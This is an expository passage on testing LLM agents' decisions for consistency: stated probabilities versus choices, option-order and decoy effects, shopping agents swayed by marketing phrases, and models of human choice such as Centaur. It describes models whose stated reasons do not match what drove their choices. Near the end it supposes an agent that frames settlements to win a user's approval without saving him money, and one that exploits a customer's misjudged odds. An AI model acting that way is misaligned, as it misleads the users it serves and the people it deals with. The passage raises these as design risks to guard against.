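*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models' stated probabilities fall short of explaining their decisions, using a test that does not require knowing the models' utilities. The study tested four model configurations on four medical tasks, each with 200 patients. In one session, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

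If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the model's decisions should add no information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one group. If the diagnosed group turns out to be ill more often, the model's decisions reflected information that the stated 30% left out.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but by different amounts. Adding Llama 4 Scout's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average. For the other three configurations the reduction was 5–6%, and for two of those the true figure could be zero. Decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception among the 16.

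*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found a closer match. Models decided whether to accept contracts, and their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The two results are compatible, because a reported probability can predict a choice well without reflecting everything that influenced it.

An agent's explanations seem less reliable than its choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted simple models to language models' choices. On new choices, the simple models predicted the option a language model chose more often than the attribute it said had driven the choice. An agent's statement that it chose a flight for its punctuality is therefore weak evidence that punctuality was the reason.

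### Option order and irrelevant alternatives

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models choices between portfolios described by their average return and its standard deviation. Each model had to reply with a single letter. The researchers could read the probability of each letter directly for models with public weights, and they estimated it for most of the others by asking repeatedly.

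None of the 12 models favoured a portfolio with a lower return and more risk, and their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1. But when both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine models chose one letter more than 95% of the time, scoring below 0.1 on an index of equal treatment.

Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias is harmless between identical portfolios, since the result is the same either way. It matters more when options are close but not identical. Suppose a booking agent picks whichever of two similar fares comes first. If the airline's pages list Basic before Plus, Plus before Flex, and Flex before Basic, the agent's choices form a cycle. The high transitivity scores don't rule this out, because the researchers asked each question in both orders and removed the effect of position before scoring, whereas a deployed agent usually sees a page only once.

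The models also reacted to irrelevant options. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others should leave the odds between those two unchanged. Scores on this test ranged from 0.920 down to 0.122. The lowest score means the odds shifted by a factor of about 15. A shift that large hardly affects a choice the model favors by 10,000 to one, but it can turn a three-to-one preference for one portfolio into a five-to-one preference for the other.

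The tests also showed that models given the same instruction differ in how much risk they accept. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with average return m and standard deviation s is worth m − β(s² + m²), and estimated β for each model. If one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, the estimates imply that GPT-4o (β = 0.007) would choose the first and GPT-4o mini (β = 0.004) the second.

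Training can reduce some of these faults. After Buchanan and Foster trained one Llama model towards two chosen levels of β, its equal-treatment score rose from 0.836 to above 0.98 at both levels. Its score on irrelevant options rose at one level but fell at the other.

### Rewording and assigned roles

An agent can give different answers to the same choice problem when the wording changes. Andrews recommends writing several descriptions of each problem and counting contradictions between the agent's answers as violations. An agent that buys insurance when the page reads "10% chance of losing your money" and declines it when the page reads "90% chance of keeping your money" has no stable preference, even if it answers each version consistently.

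Andrews reports that Wen (2025) gave models personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" and found that the models satisfied GARP substantially less often with personas than without. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will score the same with a role as without one. The tester should also compare answers only within one role, because there is no reason to expect an agent to make the same choices for two users with different tastes.

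### What moves shopping agents

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents on a task closer to real delegation. Their software altered a shopping website as the agent browsed it. Each agent saw two similar products in separate tabs and put the one it judged better in the cart. The researchers varied the order of the products and added phrases such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of them. The experiments covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the same pairs.

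The table gives the change in the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, for people and three of the models:

| Feature of the product | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 4 | 17 | −9 | 89 |
| Higher rating | 5 | 62 | 47 | 3 |
| Lower price | 9 | 25 | 33 | −1 |
| Added phrase | 10 | 13 | 37 | 1 |

GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of what it was. Most other models relied heavily on ratings. When the two products had the same rating, price became the main factor, and its effect on GPT-5's choices rose to 76 points. When both rating and price were equal, adding a phrase shifted GPT-5's choices by 53 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 56. The most effective phrase named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site.

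Some of these reactions are reasonable. A higher rating is some evidence of quality, and two of the phrases offered free shipping or a free second item, which are good reasons to buy. Reacting to order is the clearest mistake because order carries no information about the product. The comparison with people is rough because there were just thirty participants, and only the effect of the added phrases was statistically significant for them.

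An agent could pass a test of transitivity and still make choices that many users would not. Suppose it always picks the product with the higher rating and uses price only to break ties. This rule never produces a cycle, but the agent would choose a €60 kettle rated 4.5 over a €40 kettle rated 4.4.

The agents also failed to strike a sensible balance when they were told about the user. In a further experiment, six models received descriptions such as "The user is on a tight budget," and the stated preference then largely overrode everything else. When told that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents followed them almost every time. An agent may therefore treat a user's mild preference as an absolute priority.

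Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these experiments, so the figures are a reason to test for such effects but don't predict how large they will be.

### A test plan for a booking agent

The tester should first fix the agent's role by using the same prompt, with the same description of one user, in every session. Each session should start with no memory of earlier questions. Testing the agent with a second user's description requires a separate batch of tests.

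Next, a program generates sets of related events to test the probabilities, budgets to test the purchases and claims to test the portfolios. It draws prices at random to avoid ties. It then varies each problem by rewording it in several ways, swapping the order of the options, adding a fare worse than the others, and labelling one fare a best seller. It also repeats the problems at different stakes, such as a €30 train ticket and a €6,000 family holiday, because an agent that is consistent about small sums may not be about large ones. The tester should score the answers as given, without averaging over the two orders, since the user's agent will not average either. Running the same problems on a program that chooses at random will confirm that they are hard enough for an inconsistent agent to fail.

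A test report should give the size of the violations as well as their number, because ten reversals that cost €1 each matter less than one that costs €500. For probabilities, the size is the guaranteed Dutch book profit. For purchases, the tester can report both the CCEI, which reflects the worst purchase, and the amount a trader could extract, which is positive whenever GARP fails. The share of choices that change when the options swap places is easy for anyone to understand.

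If the violations are small, the tester can fit a utility function to the choices and compare it with what the user wants. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses this approach for medical diagnosis, combining a model's stated probabilities with its decisions to infer how it weighs different errors. For the booking agent, the tester could look at how much it pays to save time. An agent that always pays €30 more for a flight that is an hour shorter, but never €60 more, values an hour at between €30 and €60. If the user would pay only €20, the agent is consistent but will buy tickets that are too expensive, so the designer has to correct its utilities before it books anything.

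## Building agents that choose as people do

A simulated customer who never violates a postulate is usually a poor simulation. A company may want to test a price on simulated customers before offering it to real ones, and an economist may want to run a market with simulated traders. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, suggest other uses, such as simulated patients for psychiatrists to practise on and simulated students for planning a curriculum. An agent that bargains also has to predict what the other person will do. In all these cases, a simulated or predicted choice that violates independence is correct if the person would have made it.

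Agents that simulate a group of people often need to reproduce a mixture of behaviours. About half of the money managers who bet on the Dow Jones index made the typical reversal, and most of the others were consistent. A simulated panel in which everyone reversed would be nearly as inaccurate as one in which nobody did.

Agents used as training partners also need to behave as people do. Someone who practises a salary negotiation with a language model may learn habits that fail with a real employer. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews experiments with strategic games and finds that language models mostly play more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to the theoretical solution than people do.

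### How closely language models resemble people

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested mostly small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, with one test for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms:

- **Completeness:** the model answered each question twice, with the options in a different order. A changed answer or a reply that the options were incomparable counted as a violation.
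- **Transitivity:** the model compared every pair in a set of three options. Some sets were moral, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent or telling the truth.
- **Continuity:** the model chose between a certain $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rose in steps of five percentage points, and the model was supposed to switch to the gamble only once.
- **Independence:** the model compared two options, then compared them again after the researchers had mixed both with the same third option.

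Models that reasoned before answering complied with the postulates more often than models that didn't, across families and sizes. This is good evidence that reasoning makes answers steadier, but weaker evidence about independence, because the prompts for the last two tests told the model to maximize its money. A model that follows this instruction and calculates correctly will pass, whatever it would have chosen without the instruction. Also, the continuity test checks whether the model consistently prefers better odds, which is slightly different from continuity.

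In the tasks that followed, the researchers set no such goal. One task offered a certain sum or a gamble whose average payout was between 15% below and 15% above that sum. When Qwen3-4B reasoned first, it switched sharply to the gamble at the point where the average payout overtook the certain sum. Without reasoning, models often barely responded to the difference. Tak and colleagues also fitted the parameters of prospect theory and measured several other well-known human patterns:

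| | People | Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability weights | Too high for small chances, too low for large ones | Close to the stated probabilities |
| A loss against an equal gain | Counts about twice as much | Counts about the same |
| Known against unknown odds | Many prefer known odds | Prefers known odds more strongly than people do |
| Prices for small items such as mugs | Ask more to sell than they would pay | Sells at $5.17 and buys at $7.89 on average |
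| Waiting longer for money | Requires more compensation | Requires less compensation |

The differences in the first two rows bring the model closer to maximizing its average payout. The other three don't make it more rational or more like people. The difference in prices is the most dangerous for an agent that trades. People who ask more than they would pay miss some good trades, but this model asks less than it would pay, so a trader could repeatedly buy an item from it at $5.17 and sell it back at $7.89.

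Tak and colleagues suspected that the model treated selling as getting rid of something, so they told it that the item was a gift and that someone else wanted to buy it. It still asked only $4.13. They suggest that training a model to be helpful may also lead it to quote "fair" prices. All the models they tested showed the reversed pattern. The result for waiting is less general, since the larger Qwen3-8B did require more compensation for longer delays.

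Larger commercial models also choose differently from people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, presented in several ways. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes its average payout. For conversational models, this correlation was below 0.5. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. The gap between models and people would probably be smaller for everyday gambles, because the study's pairs seem to be ones where people depart especially far from maximizing their average payout. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

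Model size has a less uniform effect. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. A designer who needs simulated investors therefore has to choose a model that matches people on the particular task, rather than choosing by capability alone.

### Two ways of adding emotion

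Fear makes people more cautious and anger makes them bolder, so a realistic simulation may need moods. Tak and colleagues induced them either by prompting the model to pretend to feel an emotion or by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations directly. They derived these changes from texts that people had labelled by emotion.

Prompts usually shifted choices in the same direction as people's, but much too far. A model given a mild fear prompt never gambled, however good the odds, and one given an anger prompt gambled even when the average payout was worse than the certain sum. Softer wording did not reliably reduce these effects. Steering produced smaller changes that still depended on the odds, as they do in people, and stronger steering had a larger effect. But its effects were less reliable and varied between models.

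Neither steering nor the prompt was better on every task. Sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds. Steering reproduced this effect in Qwen3-4B, while the prompt made the aversion slightly stronger. Sad people give more in welfare payments, and angry people give less. The prompt had no consistent effect on the model's payments, and steering increased them for both emotions.

The models' written reasoning suggests why the methods differ. Offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, a model with a fear prompt worked out what a frightened person would do and took the $100. The steered model also took the $100, but only after writing that it was shaking and repeatedly losing track of the question. A simulation may therefore match a frightened person's choice through confusion, and may fail when the question changes. Both methods also reduced compliance with the axioms a little, and stronger doses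 reduced it more. That may be acceptable in a simulated investor, but it is a fault in an agent that spends someone's money, because a seller could influence it with emotional language.

### Models trained on human choices

A language model begins as a base model, which learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, reason or process images. Binz and colleagues measured how post-training affects a model's similarity to humans, using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Post-trained models predicted the participants' responses less well than the base models they came from. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

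These effects are small, but the gap for instruction-following Qwen models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Adding facts about a participant, such as age, nationality and education, hardly changed the predictions. A prompt like "you are a 35-year-old teacher from Spain" may still help to simulate a population, but it is a poor way to predict a particular teacher's choices.

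More post-training on human choices can also bring a model closer to people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory and learning. They trained a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original model, only on the participants' responses, and held back a tenth of the participants for testing.

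They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the response a person actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 on held-out participants, which means it typically gave the person's actual response a probability of about 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%), and specialized psychological models, including one based on prospect theory, scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur outperformed the specialized models in all but one experiment.

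Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data. One used a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Other experiments added a third option to a two-option task or tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover. When Centaur generated its own sequences of choices, they varied much as people's did. In one learning task, for example, some simulated participants planned ahead, some relied on past rewards, and others did both.

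Centaur also shares at least one human weakness, as it predicts artificial players less accurately than human ones. In a study where participants had to predict another player's moves, it was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% about artificial ones, which mirrors the original human results. This weakness is realistic in a simulated person, but a bargaining agent would need a different model for predicting other software.

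### Criticism of Centaur and its successors

Some researchers suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. For example, someone who has pressed the left button ten times will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without understanding the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes studies in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy after researchers removed the instructions or left only the participant's past choices.

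Oh and Gobet then trained 14 smaller models on the same data and removed information more selectively. When they kept the format of each experiment but replaced what participants saw and the results they received with generic text, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Of two tasks, trial order mattered only in the one where it should. Simple repetition therefore can't explain these models' accuracy, although the tests leave open how much Centaur itself relies on it.

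Their results also show that such accuracy can be limited to familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in those experiments. All 14 models beat the best untrained base model on that test, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Larger models transferred better, and Binz and colleagues (2026) found that Centaur still improved on its base model in new tasks. A good score in familiar laboratory experiments is weak evidence that a model will predict behaviour in shops, so a designer who wants simulated shoppers should test them on real shopping data.

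Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing a mechanism, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs does not show that a system thinks as they do. These objections are serious for psychology but matter less to a company that only wants a forecast. They matter more to the company when it changes something that did not vary in the data, such as by introducing a new kind of fare, because without a mechanism there is little reason to expect the observed pattern of choices to continue.

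Several successors to Centaur try to go beyond laboratory experiments or to be easier to understand. Oh and Gobet mention Socrates, which learned from social science surveys, and GeCCo, which has a language model write a psychological theory as a short program. GeCCo matched or exceeded Centaur, and a designer can read the program. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares Centaur and Socrates with OSim-8B, which learned from conversations, social simulations and role-play.

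*Cross-Centaur* (2026) is closer to what a delegated agent needs. It uses a description of one experiment and a person's behaviour in it to predict how the same person will behave in another. Its negative log-likelihood on test data was 0.11 lower than Centaur's (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.17). With this kind of model, an agent could use a traveller's ticket choices to predict how they will react to a delay.

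### What language models expect of people

A designer who has no data on human choices may ask a language model what a person would do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this on 9,831 choices between gambles from a large experiment. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the strategy of picking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

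Asking for an immediate answer made the predictions less rational but no more accurate, and GPT-4-Turbo appeared to ignore the probabilities in some cases. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

People also tend to make the mistake of assuming that others choose rationally. In a second task, the models had to infer what someone liked from what they had picked, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. A reviewer who checks a simulation by reading its answers may therefore find it convincing even when it is wrong, so the check has to use people's recorded choices.

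The newer evidence is mixed. In the study by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, reasoning models chose almost as if they maximized average payout, but those were the models' own choices, which can differ from the choices they predict. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) comes closer to measuring expectations. Kim had 28 models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do so, they all pick 0. People most often pick numbers between about 22 and 33.

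Twenty-one of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guessed higher against people (median 20) than against other AI models (median 0). A guess of 20 is right if the average is 30, so these models predicted people's play roughly correctly. Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but it only requires predicting that different opponents will play differently.

This game is also famous, so the models may be reproducing accounts of human play from their training data. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that language models retrieve a standard depth of reasoning for each category of game instead of working it out. Kim's result therefore shows that newer models don't always predict fully rational behaviour, but not that they can predict people's choices between unfamiliar gambles.

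### When a postulate improves predictions

Training a model on choices that satisfy the postulates can improve its predictions of people who violate them. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts any series of numbers, on 50-period histories of artificial consumers who bought three goods at changing prices. A program drew baskets at random and kept each one only if the consumer's whole history still satisfied GARP, the test of whether some utility function fits a set of purchases.

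They then tested the model on 154 real people in an investment experiment. It used 35 of each person's choices to predict the ones that followed, given the prices. Its error was 31% lower than the original Chronos-2's for the next choice and 17–18% lower over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices, even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP.

Over ten choices, the new model was better for 121 people and worse for 33. It tended to predict people better when they were more consistent, but consistency was too weak a guide to decide whom to use the model for.

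It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GARP. The artificial consumers also spent their whole budget every time, and their prices came from a range similar to the experiment's. Aguiar and Kashaev did not train a comparison model on purchases that had these features but violated GARP. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) suggests that such features of the training data matter. Its model, trained on artificial calculations, predicted people's choices best when the probabilities and amounts in those calculations appeared as often as they do in real life.

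There is nevertheless a general reason why a false postulate can help. Suppose a person takes an 80% chance of €4,000 over a certain €3,000 in 40% of cases, and takes the €4,000 gamble in 60% of cases when both probabilities are divided by four. A forecaster has n answers to each question and wants to estimate the two percentages. One method estimates each percentage from its own answers, with an expected squared error of

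0.4 × 0.6 / n = 0.24/n.

The other method assumes independence and a constant rate of careless answers, so that the percentages should be equal, and uses the average of all the answers for both. This estimate is wrong by 0.1 on average, but it varies less because it uses twice as much data. Its expected squared error is

0.1² + 0.12/n.

| Answers to each question | Separate estimates | One shared estimate |
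|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 12 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The false assumption improves predictions when there are fewer than 12 answers to each question and worsens them when there are more. This may partly explain why an expected utility model did as well as a language model in Ellis and Huang's experiment, where each person had made only 13 choices. A forecaster can get much of the benefit of both methods by starting from the postulate and relying on it less as evidence about the person accumulates.

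### Separating the agent's rule from its model of people

A delegated agent often has to be consistent itself while dealing with people who aren't. The designer can give it a model of people that is separate from its own decision rule. The model predicts how someone will respond to each action the agent might take, and the choices it predicts can violate any postulate that people violate. The decision rule treats the person's response as an uncertain event, much as a booking agent treats a possible delay on the first leg of a trip. If this rule maximizes expected utility, the agent's choices satisfy independence whatever responses the model predicts.

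Suppose an agent acts for a builder whose customer is suing him. The customer has an 80% chance of winning €4,000, so a hearing would cost the builder €3,200 on average. The builder wants to pay as little as possible on average. The agent can make one settlement offer, and if the customer refuses it, the case goes to a hearing.

With the usual prospect-theory figures, a typical customer values an 80% chance of €4,000 the same as a certain €2,270. Customers differ, so suppose the agent's model of people gives these chances of acceptance:

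| Offer | Chance that the customer accepts | Average cost to the builder |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | – | €3,200 |
| €2,300 | 50% | €2,750 |
| €2,600 | 90% | €2,660 |
| €2,900 | 98% | €2,906 |

For the €2,600 offer, the average cost is 0.9 × 2,600 + 0.1 × 3,200 = €2,660. This is the lowest in the table, so the agent offers €2,600.

An agent that expected the customer to maximize average winnings would do worse. It would predict that the customer would refuse anything below €3,200, so it would make no offer, and the builder would pay €3,200 on average. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a language model would make this mistake.

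An agent that used prospect theory for its own choices as well would also do worse. People tend to underweight an 80% chance of a loss, so this agent would treat the hearing as being as bad as a certain loss of about €2,530. It would therefore reject a €2,600 settlement as too expensive and offer €2,300 instead. It would pay €2,750 on average, even though its predictions about the customer were just as good.

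Kim's game has a similar structure, since a model that plays to win should pick 0 if it expects to face perfect reasoners and about 20 if it expects to face people.

The separation also makes it easier to take advantage of people. The builder's agent saves money because the customer dislikes risk. The settlement may suit both sides if the customer knows the odds and prefers certainty, but if the customer has misjudged the odds, the agent profits from a mistake. The designer can limit this by requiring the agent to disclose its estimate of the odds or by setting a minimum offer. Either limit belongs in the agent's own rule, because a more accurate model of the customer would only help the agent find such mistakes.

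### When the inconsistent person is the user

The example assumed that the builder wants the lowest average cost. Suppose instead that he reacts to losses as people usually do. Before the hearing, he says he would rather risk the hearing than pay €2,600 to settle. After losing €4,000, he says the agent should have settled. A good model of people could predict both statements, but it can't determine which one the agent should have followed.

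The builder's approval of a result may depend on what he compares it with, so the model's prediction of his approval can be a misleading measure of how good the result is. Paying €2,600 feels like saving €1,400 if the agent first mentions the possible €4,000, but like losing €300 if it first mentions an offer of €2,300. An agent that maximized predicted approval would learn to mention the €4,000 first, which would make the builder happier with the settlement without saving him any money. It could even prefer a worse settlement that it knew how to present well.

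The model of people is still useful for predicting what the builder will do. If he is likely to cancel a settlement the next morning, the agent should account for that, as it does for the customer's refusal. But the agent's utilities have to come from another source. Before negotiations start, the agent can show the builder what each policy would cost over ten such disputes. With the offers above, aiming for the lowest average cost would cost about €26,600, and going to every hearing about €32,000. He can then choose a policy, knowing that in some of those disputes he will pay €2,600 when he might have paid nothing.
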